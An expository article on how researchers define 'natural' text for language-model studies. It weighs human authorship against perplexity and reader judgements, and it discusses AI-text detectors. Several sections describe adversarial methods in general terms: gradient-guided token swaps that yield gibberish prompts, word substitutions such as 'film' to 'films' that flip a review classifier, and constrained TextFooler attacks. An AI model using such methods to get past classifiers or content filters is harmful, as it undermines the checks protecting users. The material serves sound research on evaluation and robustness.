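# Human authorship as a test of whether text is natural

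## What "natural text" means and why its definition matters

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the previous words, and writes by repeatedly picking a word according to those probabilities. People who study these models or attack them to find their weaknesses often want their input text to be "natural", meaning roughly the kind of text that people produce. An email is clearly natural and a row of random syllables clearly isn't, but people disagree once a computer has helped produce the text. A researcher then has to say which property makes a text natural, and the obvious candidates lead to different answers, sometimes even for very plain sentences.

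One possible definition, the authorship test, counts a text as natural if and only if a person wrote it. A common alternative is perplexity, a number computed from the words with a language model.

### Optimised text and adversarial text

Optimised text is produced by a search. Someone chooses an effect to have on a model, and a program proposes candidate strings (sequences of characters, considered apart from who produced them or how). The program scores each string by how well it achieves the effect, keeps the best, alters them and scores again. Because it scores strings only by their effect, the text it produces may be meaningless.

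Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, ran a harmless version of this search. They trained a small model on children's stories and gave it an ordinary prompt, "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." They collected the model's continuations and searched for a different prompt that made those continuations about as probable. They scored each candidate by the average gap between the continuations' log-probabilities under the two prompts. A gap of zero would mean that both prompts had the same effect on the model's output. At each step the program swapped tokens (words or pieces of words), using the model's gradients to estimate which swaps would shrink the gap. The resulting string looks like noise to a reader, beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat" and ending with "dancers", but the model continues it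 much as it continues the sentence about Tom.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a related search for garbled strings that a model can translate back into the original sentence. The search scores candidates on several models at once so that the result isn't specific to one model.

Optimisation often produces gibberish, but this isn't part of its definition, because optimised text can also be perfectly readable. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a searcher that is itself a language model. It learns by trial and reward to write prompts in ordinary language that bring out a chosen behaviour in another model.

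Adversarial text is input that someone writes or searches for to make a model err or break its rules. Its purpose defines it, whereas optimised text is defined by the method used to produce it, so the two categories overlap only in part. The "Bee Squeak" string is optimised but harmless, and a person can write an adversarial trick question by hand without using an optimiser. Much of the academic work concerns text that is both adversarial and optimised. For example, a program might take a film review that a classifier correctly labels as positive and replace words until the label changes.

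### Why researchers want such text to stay natural

The definition matters partly because gibberish is easy to screen out. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes that perplexity can flag garbled text without a reference sentence. Melamed and colleagues could also tell optimised prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy by running a simple classifier on the model's internal activations. An attack that works only in gibberish may therefore pose little threat to a system with a filter.

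Fake news and phishing emails have to get past a machine and then persuade a person. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) therefore argue, in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, that an altered text is a real threat to a system with human readers only if those readers still understand its intended meaning and don't suspect that a computer produced it.

Finally, the definition matters for judging what a test result shows about ordinary use. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to bring out more than 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in language models, of a kind that often comes to light only after widespread use. Such searches can be very large. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Chowdhury and colleagues made roughly a million attempts to get one model to lash out at the user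 in anger, and found no prompt that did it. When a search that large does succeed, it shows that a bad input exists, but not whether any user would ever type it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised this worry in 2026, warning that prompt optimisation can find highly specific inputs that break a model but that users are unlikely to send in that form.

The definition of "natural" matters partly because attacks that look more natural can succeed less often. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) built a generator of natural-looking attacks and compared it with two established word-replacement methods. On hate-speech data, human raters judged 73% of the examples from one version of the generator natural, against 53% and 27% for the older methods. The same examples fooled the target classifier 21% of the time, against 69% and 30%. These figures are rough because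 there were only 150 examples per method. Still, a researcher who discards "unnatural" attacks before counting successes could report a very different success rate depending on how they define the word.

### Perplexity and the model inside it

Perplexity measures how surprising a string is to a particular language model. Take a string of $N$ tokens, and let $p_1$ be the probability that the model gives to the first token, $p_2$ the probability that it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on up to $p_N$. The perplexity is then

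$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{-(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \cdots + \ln p_N)/N} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

*Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (2026) gives both forms. The one on the right is easier to calculate by hand, by multiplying the token probabilities, taking the reciprocal of the product, and then taking the N-th root.

Suppose a model gives the four words "please confirm by noon" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words at every step. Suppose a second model, trained on few office emails, gives the same words the probabilities 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/16. The product is 1/65,536 and the perplexity is 16. A researcher who calls text natural when its perplexity is below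 10 would accept the same phrase using the first model and reject it using the second.

Perplexity depends by definition on the model used to compute it. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) quotes a definition of perplexity as relative to "a specific language model", and *Voice Under Revision* (2026) explains that a low value means the text is typical under that model's learned distribution. That distribution depends on the data the model's makers trained it on.

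The effect on real writers can be large. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared tweets in African American English with rewrites in standard American English. People wrote both versions, and a separate check found them very close in meaning. Across the models in the comparison, the typical perplexity of the original tweets was 2.89 times that of the rewrites. Yang also used a rule-based program to convert standard English into five dialects, and the ratios ranged from 1.46 for Chicano English to 4.92 for Singaporean English. These ratios are weaker evidence about speakers, since no speaker wrote those texts. Putting the standard versions of the tweets into alternating capitals cut their perplexity to 0.38 times its former value, though few people would call the result more natural. The drop probably occurs because the capitals break words into many small tokens, each easy to predict from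 the one before.

Low perplexity is not evidence that a person wrote a text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities in a small set of examples, and a well-formed sentence with the word "carrot" in an unexpected place had the highest. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) reports a perplexity under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, of 23.69 for human reference text and 9.03 for the output of a model used to make AI text sound human. If lower perplexity meant more natural text, the model's output would rank as more natural than the human text.

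Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, doubts that a better model could fix this by learning human writing as a whole, because there may be no such whole to learn. Pupils sitting an exam, novelists who keep redrafting the same passage and scientists working in a language they learned later in life probably don't all write in one consistent way. Any single distribution of "human text" would depend on somebody's choice of which humans and settings to include.

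Defining natural text directly by the training data doesn't solve the problem. Melamed and colleagues found that optimised prompts rely on tokens that are rare in training data, which suggests defining natural text as text made of common tokens. But they could check this for only two of their models, because they didn't have the training text for the others. Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, points out that Meta has released the weights of its Llama models but not the pre-training data. By Meta's own account, about 0.11% of the training data for Llama 2 was Italian, which is little evidence for deciding which Italian sentences are natural. Some models, such as Microsoft's Phi family, learned mostly from text that other models had generated, so what is typical under these models may partly reflect what is typical of model output.

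### The authorship test and its three readings

The authorship test defines natural text without reference to a model, so whether a text is natural doesn't depend on the contents of a training set or change when a company releases a new model. But "a text is natural if and only if a person wrote it" can easily be read in three ways.

On the history reading, calling a text natural means that a person *did* write it. This is a claim about provenance, or how the text was produced. Schnell uses Z for a document's complete history and X for its finished words. Any label such as "human" or "AI" is a function of Z, but a reader has only X, and different histories can produce the same X.

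On the possibility reading, text is natural if a person *could have* written it. Researchers often use something like this in practice. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies computer-use agents, scores the realism of an instruction partly by whether a typical user could plausibly issue it. The word "plausibly" matters because anyone could type the "Bee Squeak" string, so practically all text would pass a test of bare possibility. To apply the plausibility standard, researchers have to specify who might write the text and in what situation.

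On the appearance reading, text is natural if it looks as if a person wrote it, either to readers or by some statistical measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues define naturalness as the perception that humans produced the text. In an earlier evaluation of the Italian model GePpeTto, which Nissim describes, native speakers of Italian judged whether a passage read like something a native speaker would produce.

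Appearance and history come apart in both directions. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people a mixture of untouched reviews and reviews in which a program had replaced some words. The participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts of being computer-altered, so about two in five passed. They also suspected 21.43% of the untouched ones. (The questionnaire told them in advance that some texts came from a program, which probably made them warier than they would be over their morning email.)

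A single paper can also mix these readings. Gabriel and colleagues describe natural examples as ones that "could be written by humans", which is about possibility, but they ask raters to judge whether a text is coherent, well-formed and likely to be human-written, which is about appearance. Under the history reading, the 73% from their experiment would drop to zero, because a model generated all of those examples.

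### One sentence with three histories

Three offices could produce the same sentence, "The meeting has moved to Thursday, please confirm", in different ways. In the first, a manager thinks of it and types it. In the second, a language model generates it for an automatic notice. In the third, an employee asks a model for a short message, gets this sentence and retypes it into an email.

| What happened | Did a person write it? | Could a person have written it? | Does it look as if a person wrote it? |
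| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person composed and typed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model generated it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person copied it from a model | Depends on what "write" means | Yes | Yes |

The string is the same in all three offices. Any given model will assign it the same perplexity each time, and a reader who sees only the sentence has no basis for telling the cases apart. Only the provenance differs, so only the history reading can separate them. But that reading doesn't clearly classify the employee who copies, because she typed the message and decided to send it, while the model chose the words. Her sentence is natural if writing means typing, but not if it means composing.

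People who disagree about the authorship test disagree mainly over four questions:

1. Do people write adversarial text themselves, so that the test would count some attacks as natural?
2. Who is the author when a person and an AI system have both worked on a text?
3. Can anyone tell from the finished words alone who wrote them, whether by reading or with a detector, a program that estimates whether a text came from an AI system?
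4. How much can outside evidence add, whether a watermark (a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that the holder of a key can test for) or a digital signature (a cryptographic value showing that a key holder approved exactly these bytes)?

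## The case for counting text as natural when a person wrote it

The authorship test is easiest to defend on the history reading, under which only a text's origin matters. The test is hard to apply because a reader usually sees only the words. But relying on origin also gives the test its main advantages over scores that a program computes from the words.

### What a definition gains by looking at origin

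Retraining a model can change a text's scores but not its origin. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on scientific abstracts that OpenAI's GPT 5.4 had generated. Just after the model's release in March 2026, Pangram classed only 34.0% of the abstracts as fully or partly AI-written. Its results improved considerably after an update in May. A model had generated the abstracts in both months, so their status under the authorship test didn't change.

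Different programs' scores can also move in opposite directions after the same change. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had models do the same tasks under differently worded instructions, then scored the resulting Russian texts for machine-likeness in four ways. The change of wording lowered three of the scores and raised the fourth. The authorship test gives the same result for all of these texts, because a model wrote all of them.

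The test also accepts human writing to which a model assigns low probability. Yang's tweets in African American English, for example, count as natural because people wrote them, despite their high perplexity. So do misspellings and text in languages that are rare in models' training data. Kazakh writers use the Cyrillic alphabet, but *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) reports that their text routinely contains Latin letters that look identical to Cyrillic ones. Readers won't notice the substitution, but it changes the string that a program processes. Ozaman ran five public detectors, all trained on English, on Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4% of them as AI-written. Another flagged none, but it also flagged none of the machine-written passages.

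Even carefully designed filters on a text's words can exclude real writing. Ozaman kept only passages that a language-identification program labelled as Cyrillic Kazakh with at least 90% confidence, and later marked some passages as defective because they were partly in Russian. Those checks make sense for a study of Kazakh, but a message in which a bilingual writer switches between Kazakh and Russian would probably fail both, even though it would pass the authorship test.

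Odd wording can have several causes, and the words alone may not show which. In *Web spam*, Kilgarriff and Suchomel compared two large collections of English web pages, one from 2008 and one from 2012, and found that words such as "comfortableness" and "jewelries" had become far more common. They considered whether a program was generating word forms for spam, people learning English were applying regular rules to irregular words, or the writers spoke a variety of English where these forms are normal. "Jewelries" is close to impossible in Kilgarriff's own British English, but he didn't take this as evidence that no person would write it. A filter that removed the odd forms would remove all three kinds of text. The authorship test keeps text by learners and dialect speakers and rejects the program's output, but someone has to find out who or what produced each text.

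Another argument is that people who write something usually mean to communicate it, and can explain what they meant, correct the text or take the blame for it. Robyn Speer, who maintained a database of word counts, had this in mind when describing AI-generated web pages as "written by no one to communicate nothing" in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* (2024).

Courts sometimes rely on this link between a text and its writer. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes the case of the Unabomber, an American who sent bombs by post and published a manifesto. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", connected the manifesto to other writings by Ted Kaczynski. Each is ordinary by itself, but the combination came from one person's habits. The method works only if a person's habits produced the text, and Mikros warns that since ChatGPT it has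 become increasingly hard to assume that one person wrote a document without a machine's help.

The argument from communication is weaker than the other two, because authorship and responsibility do not always go together. Kilgarriff and Suchomel describe "content farms", businesses that pay people poorly to write large numbers of articles, mainly to bring visitors to advertisements. The writers often have little they want to tell anyone. An office that sends out an automatic notice is responsible for it even if nobody there wrote the words. A researcher who cares mainly about accountability might therefore do better to ask who approved a text than who wrote it.

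### "Naturally occurring" language in corpus linguistics

Linguists defined natural language by its origin long before chatbots. Corpus linguistics studies language through corpora, which are large collections of real speech and writing. Hunston, in *Corpora in Applied Linguistics*, a standard handbook, defines the "naturally occurring language" in a corpus as language from natural contexts, "not as the result of elicitation or introspection". Elicitation means that a researcher got someone to produce the language for a study, and introspection means that a linguist made up an example based on what sounded right to them. McEnery (2012), in *Corpus Linguistics*, likewise contrasts attested use with sentences that someone constructs while reflecting on language.

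Neither definition depends on how probable or fluent the words are. Corpus builders also record facts about a text's origin that the words may not reveal. Hunston gives the example of a corpus of papers by students at US universities, where records about the writers let users select papers by level of study or by whether English is the writer's native language.

This is good precedent for looking at provenance, but it isn't quite the authorship test, because Hunston's definition excludes some text that people certainly wrote. If a linguist invents "The horse that the dog chased slept" to illustrate a point of grammar, the sentence isn't naturally occurring in Hunston's sense, even though a person wrote it. The same is true of a trick question that a volunteer composes for an experiment on language models. The definition assumes a human writer and also requires an ordinary setting.

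Which version to use depends on the researcher's question. The invented sentence counts if the question is whether a model fails on anything a person would write, but it probably shouldn't count if the question is how often the model will fail in ordinary use, because nobody sent it for an ordinary reason.

### Using a date in place of an author

Researchers who build detectors need examples they can confidently label as human. Asking every writer isn't practical, so they go by when the text was written. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and text that existed before then can't have come from ChatGPT or any later system.

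Ren and colleagues describe the usual way to train a detector of AI-written text. A researcher collects text from before 2022, labels it human, and has a language model rewrite each item to produce an AI-written counterpart on the same subject. The detector then learns to separate the two groups. For their own study, Ren and colleagues sampled 10,000 abstracts of scientific papers from every second year between 2010 and 2020. In their experiments on evading detectors, all the human text came from 2020 abstracts. They had no statement from the scientists about how the abstracts were written, and relied on the year to label them human.

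Other recent work depends on similar cut-off dates. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes a collection of more than 370,000 human texts, from legislation to user reviews, that excludes every dataset from after ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 34,925 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018 and calls their human origin an assumption. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) uses posts and comments from January 2021 to November 2022 as its human baseline.

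Evidence of a text's date has to come from outside the text. Ozaman used copies that other people had stored, including a Wikipedia archive from 1 May 2022 and pages that a web crawler had saved before ChatGPT's release. A date mentioned inside a text is much weaker evidence, since a model can also write "March 2019". In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to judge who wrote various texts and explain its answers. On texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy about who wrote the wording was 80.3%. When it argued that such a text must predate language models because of a date in it, its accuracy fell to 35.4%.

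An early date also doesn't make a collection typical of human writing. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers and found that researchers mostly used whatever human texts were available, without controlling for the task or the editorial rules the writers had worked under. In Kirichenko's own corpus, a program given only each document's source could separate human from machine text almost perfectly. A difference between the two groups might therefore be due mostly to a website's house style.

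### Why wordfreq stopped

Human language is harder to study when researchers can't be sure that people wrote the text they collect, as the wordfreq project shows. This free software library reports how often words occur in more than 40 languages, using data up to 2021 from Wikipedia, news, books, social media and the open web. In 2024 Speer announced that there would be no further updates, writing, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans."

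Speer gave the example of "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. The new count would accurately reflect how often the word appears on web pages, but it would be a poor guide to how often people say or write it. Speer wanted to measure people's use of the word, so the project needed an authorship test even though it never stated one.

Speer had other reasons for ending wordfreq besides AI text. Speer complained that X no longer offered its raw data and that Reddit was charging more for its archives than most buyers could pay, and didn't want to do work that might benefit generative AI. So wordfreq's end shows that an experienced maintainer, who had dealt with spam for years, no longer thought it worth trying to separate recent human text from machine text with the sources available, but it doesn't prove that nobody could.

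### What a frozen collection misses

A collection that stops in 2022 can't contain words and habits that arose later. In Kilgarriff and Suchomel's two collections, the word "twitter" rose from 1.1 occurrences per million words in 2008 to 54.9 in 2012, because the service had become popular. A researcher in 2012 who accepted only text from 2008 would have thought a common word was rare. The gap between ChatGPT's release and late 2026 is about as long. The change could be larger in Kazakhstan, which is officially moving from Cyrillic to a Latin-based alphabet. Ozaman's human passages are all in Cyrillic, so if the switch goes ahead they will look less and less like what Kazakhs write.

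Ren and colleagues measured the effect of this ageing by pretending that language models had spread after 2010. They trained a detector on human text from 2010 and tested it on later text that they could safely assume was human. It correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is AI-written drifted by about the same amount, from 2.3% of sentences in the 2010 abstracts to 15.1% in the 2020 ones, when the true share was presumably close to zero in both years. The method counted changes in how scientists wrote as evidence of AI.

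The damage so far may be smaller than this suggests. Ren and colleagues applied several methods to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, and Pangram's estimate of AI use was close to that of a method they had designed to adapt to new text. They suggest that a large enough, professionally trained detector can compensate for the ageing, at least for now. But nobody can check this against a large collection of recent writing known to be by humans, because none exists.

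The only remedy they know of is to pay people to write new text and make sure they don't use AI. This is expensive, and Ren and colleagues note that paid writing also differs from human writing in general. Such writing would pass the authorship test, but under Hunston's definition it is elicited language, so a corpus linguist wouldn't call it naturally occurring.

### Machine text from before 2022

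One objection to using a text's date to judge whether a person wrote it is that machines were producing text long before ChatGPT. Software filled in templates, translation programs translated whole websites, and OpenAI's GPT-2 could write paragraphs in 2019. Spammers cut up real advertisements, shuffled the sentences and swapped words for synonyms from a thesaurus. Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports Speer's view that spam in the older wordfreq sources was manageable and often identifiable. Kilgarriff and Suchomel, however, called spam the biggest difference between their 2008 and 2012 collections, and had to read each example properly to recognise it as spam.

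Machine translation is a particular problem for less common languages. After cleaning the collection, Ozaman checked 52 of the Kazakh passages labelled as human, and 5 of them read like machine translation. This count is rough, because Ozaman judged the passages alone and knew their labels. The authorship test is especially attractive for languages that models handle badly, but an early date may be the weakest evidence of a human author in those same languages.

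The reply is that a stand-in for authorship needs to be only nearly right if the aim is to describe a population. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a "human" collection is really machine text. Let $h$ be the share of the human texts that have some feature, such as containing a question, and $m$ the share of the machine texts that have it. The share $q$ that a researcher measures is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)h + \varepsilon m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q - h = \varepsilon (m - h).$$

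Since $m$ and $h$ both lie between 0 and 1, the error can't be larger than $\varepsilon$. If 6% of the collection is machine text, and questions appear in 20% of the human texts and 60% of the machine texts, the researcher measures 22.4% instead of 20%, which is close enough for many purposes.

The approximation isn't close enough for rare words. Kilgarriff and Suchomel looked up "lethiferous", an old word for "deadly", in their 2012 collection and found that 12 of its 14 uses were spam, which made the word look seven times as common as it otherwise would have. A text's date also doesn't establish who wrote it, because a machine translation in a 2018 web archive has the same date as the human writing stored beside it.

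The reply works better for false accusations. Suppose a detector flags 1% of a collection that is 6% machine text. If every flagged text is human, the true false-positive rate is 1/94, or about 1.06%. If the detector flagged only machine text, the true rate is zero. A small amount of machine text can therefore make a detector look much less fair than it is but can hide very little unfairness, so a high error rate still needs checking. In Ozaman's check, 33 of the 52 passages were sound Kazakh with no sign of translation or damage, and the detector with the 81.4% rate flagged 28 of those 33. Machine text hidden in the collection can't explain a rate that high.

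## The case for judging the words instead of their origin

Many researchers treat naturalness as a property of the text itself, like its length or spelling. On this view, a reader can judge whether a sentence is natural from its words, without knowing who wrote it.

### Two identical strings

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that a classifier correctly labelled negative: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." When a search program changed "film" to "films", the classifier labelled the review positive. An annoyed filmgoer could plausibly have typed the version with "films".

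The classifier computes its label from the characters it receives, so it would mislabel the filmgoer's copy in the same way as the program's copy. A filter in front of the classifier would have to block both copies or let both through. Yet under the authorship test, only the filmgoer's copy is natural. If "natural" is supposed to help explain what a model does or what a filter should do, the two copies must be equally natural.

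This argument works if "natural" describes the text itself, as "grammatical" does, but not if it describes where the text came from, as "genuine" does. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still not genuine, even if every shop accepts it. A linguist who counts how people use "films" needs "natural" to describe origin, but a researcher who only wants to know how a classifier handles an input does not.

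Probably the best argument for judging the words is that the origin of one copy of an input doesn't settle whether users will ever send it. A researcher who wants to find that out needs to know how often people write that string, and the answer is the same whether a person or a program wrote the copy being tested. If a program composes a sentence that reveals a fault, and thousands of customers also type that sentence, the fault matters, and it would be a mistake to discard the sentence because a program composed it.

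### Why the literal test can't guide a search

Suppose a researcher wants an optimiser to find natural text. The program looks for

$$\max_{x \in C} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(x) = 1,$$

where $C$ is the set of strings the program can compose, $f(x)$ measures the effect of string $x$ on the model, and $N(x)$ is 1 if the text is natural and 0 otherwise. Under the history reading of the authorship test, $N(x)$ is 0 for everything the program composes, because no person wrote any of it. The "Bee Squeak" string fails and so does the sentence about the soundtrack. The program can't do better by trying again, since it will have composed the next candidate too. A researcher who applied the test after the search would report zero natural failures, and would report the same zero for an excellent model and a terrible one.

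The one exception is a program that searches existing text instead of composing its own. For instance, it could score an archive of 10,000 messages that customers typed and keep the one with the largest effect. That message is optimised text that a person wrote. But the program can't change the wording, and the archive may not contain any message that triggers the fault.

To let a program compose candidate texts and still rule some of them out, defenders of the authorship test have to ask whether a person *could have* written each one. But the answer depends on the words, not on who wrote them, so for the purpose of guiding a search, the defenders have accepted their opponents' view.

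Requirements on the words can guide a search. Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a goal plus a list of yes-or-no constraints, which may cover meaning, grammar, the number of changed characters, and whether a reader would suspect a change. They illustrate the last with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing the opening to "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning and is grammatical enough, but a reader may suspect that someone tampered with the line.

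They then tightened the constraints on TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms. The new version required closer similarity between old and new words and between old and new sentences, and it rejected changes that introduced errors found by a grammar checker. Human judges distinguished real film-review sentences from altered ones with 69.2% accuracy for the original program and 58.8% for the stricter one, where guessing would give 50%. The attack's success rate on those reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Only the similarity scores and the grammar checker guided the search, and the judges saw just the results.

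### From "could have written" to "would be likely to write"

Taken literally, the test "a person could have written it" is as useless to an optimiser as the authorship test. A person can type anything, so every candidate passes, whereas the authorship test rejects them all.

The obvious repair is to ask whether a person would be *likely* to write the string. That requires a population of writers. Let $P_W(x)$ be the probability that a writer from population $W$, in some specified situation, produces the string $x$. A researcher could call $x$ natural if this probability is above a threshold. But any particular sentence of thirty words is extremely improbable, even if it's perfectly ordinary, so the researcher has to correct for length. A standard way to do so is to take the average per token and call $x$ natural if

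$$P_W(x)^{-1/N} \le c$$

for some cut-off $c$, where $N$ is now the number of tokens. The left-hand side is the formula for perplexity, with a human population in place of a language model. So a definition that was supposed to avoid distributions over text has brought one back in, and there is no standard distribution of human writing to use.

The choice of population can determine the result even for short strings, which need no correction for length. People learning English sometimes write "I have thirty years" to mean they are thirty. Suppose one in 1,000 learners writes this when introducing themselves, and one in a million native speakers does. If half of a website's users are learners, about one introduction in 2,000 contains the phrase. If 1% are learners, about one in 91,000 does. A researcher whose threshold is one in 10,000 would call the phrase natural on the first website and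 unnatural on the second.

Morris and colleagues accept a similar dependence on context. They note that a sentence that raises no suspicion in a kindergartner's homework might look suspicious in an academic paper. This is a problem for anyone who says that naturalness belongs to the string alone, since the same string could be judged differently in the two settings. Defenders of that view can reasonably reply that readers also see the surrounding document, and that a filter often has access to it too, but then a sentence is natural only relative to a setting.

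### How researchers put the question to readers

Nobody can look up $P_W(x)$, so researchers usually ask people to read the text. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 did this in different ways.

Gabriel and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a text was coherent, well-formed and likely human-written. They used 156 workers for hate speech and 79 for sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first. Three workers judged each item, and the study reports only moderate agreement. Naturalness scores depended heavily on the type of text. The word-replacement method that did worst on hate speech, at 27%, scored 64% on the sentence pairs, higher than the other word-replacement method.

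Their question also combines three properties that don't always occur together. For example, "I have thirty years" is badly formed but very likely human-written. A worker who notices both has to pick one answer, and the researchers can't tell which property the worker was judging.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked only about origin. They told participants that a computer-altered text is one in which a program has replaced some words with others, and then asked whether each text was "written by a human" or "computer-altered". (Other studies use a scale. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* is the full title of a 2021 study whose crowdworkers rated naturalness from one to five.)

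The altered texts came from nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. The attacks succeeded 25,283 times in total. Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five untouched ones, none longer than 50 words. Participants suspected between 46.5% and 68.5% of the altered texts, depending on the attack. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated least clear, and 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

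The attacks also changed what people took the reviews to mean. Participants gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 88.78% of the untouched reviews but only 71.86% of the altered ones. Earlier researchers could easily have missed problems like these because they used so few people. Dyrmishi and colleagues list eight evaluations that relied on between two and six.

Both studies are now mostly of historical interest. Programs that replace one word at a time produce clumsy phrases, such as "Gargantuan character interaction", which TextFooler made from "Great character interaction". Chatbots write whole passages fluently, so a reader who can spot a misplaced synonym may not recognize that a chatbot wrote an essay.

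### How well readers can tell now

Most people do little better than guessing when they judge whether a text is AI-generated. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. The weighted average was 58% in studies of application statements, manuscripts and essays, where readers often have a professional interest in knowing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier work with similar results, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged written self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy. In another experiment, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

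The count of two out of 24 is probably too low. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. With two raters, even a perfect score gives an interval that starts at about 34%, so it can't count as clearly above chance. This affects one study in which two application assessors for a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos also searched only one database and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results.

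*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot tell human-written news articles from model-written ones, based on 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. This is weak evidence. About 98% of the articles came from models, which leaves roughly 46 judgements of human writing if people saw the articles about equally often. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are very old by now. The paper also states that each participant judged at least five articles, which would require more than twice as many judgements as it reports.

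Readers who often use chatbots for writing can be much better at recognizing AI text than readers who don't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles, half written by journalists and half by models given the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing caught 92.7% on the same batch and wrongly flagged about 4%. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

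The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which particular words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experienced readers also knew that models write more grammatically than people, while the inexperienced ones expected the opposite.

Five people is a small sample, and the models dated from 2024. But *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) found a similar result on more varied material: 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages. That study was meant to find the upper limit of what people can do, so its figure isn't an estimate of an ordinary reader's accuracy.

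Readers' judgements also depend on what they know beforehand. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, participants recognised whether they were talking to an AI system 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them that they might be, and 52% of the time if not. Command of the language also matters, but more of it doesn't always help. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people with professional-level English detected altered text with 64.6% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the group with less command of the language and 54.8% for the group with more. There is therefore no single answer to whether a given text looks as if a person wrote it.

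### A named panel and a stated threshold

Someone who wants to judge the words can accept all of this and specify the readers. Morris and colleagues propose that an altered text counts as non-suspicious if the share of judges who call it computer-altered is at most $\varepsilon$, a threshold between 0 and 1 that the researcher states. If the researcher also reports who the judges were, what they had been told and what kind of document they thought they were reading, another researcher can repeat the test. The test can also distinguish one candidate from another, which the literal authorship test can't do.

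Readers also suspect human writing, so the threshold needs to be set with care. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that attacks should aim for the same level of suspicion as untouched texts. If a panel's five readers answer independently, and each suspects reviews at the average rates from that study (21.43% for untouched reviews and 60.33% for altered ones), the results are as follows.

| Most readers who may suspect a text before it fails | Untouched reviews that fail | Altered reviews that pass |
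| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 5 | 70% | 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 29% | 8% |
| 2 of 5 | 7% | 31% |

Real readers would tend to suspect the same texts, so the true figures would differ. But the table shows how much the result can depend on a single vote. A paper that reports "our panel judged the attacks natural" without giving the threshold omits most of the information.

The panel should also suit the purpose. If the concern is phishing, the right readers are probably ordinary office workers who haven't been warned. Five people who edit chatbot prose for a living would reject many emails that would fool those workers.

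Asking a panel of readers to judge each candidate text would be too expensive for most searches. Russell and colleagues paid their readers $2 per article. One of the search methods that Morris and colleagues tested made more than 4,400 queries to the classifier per review, on average. At $2 per judgment, asking five readers about each candidate would cost over $44,000 per attempted attack. Short reviews would be cheaper to judge than articles, but not by enough. In practice, a program has to use automatic substitutes during the search, and their results can differ a lot from readers' judgments. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants who compared altered texts with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

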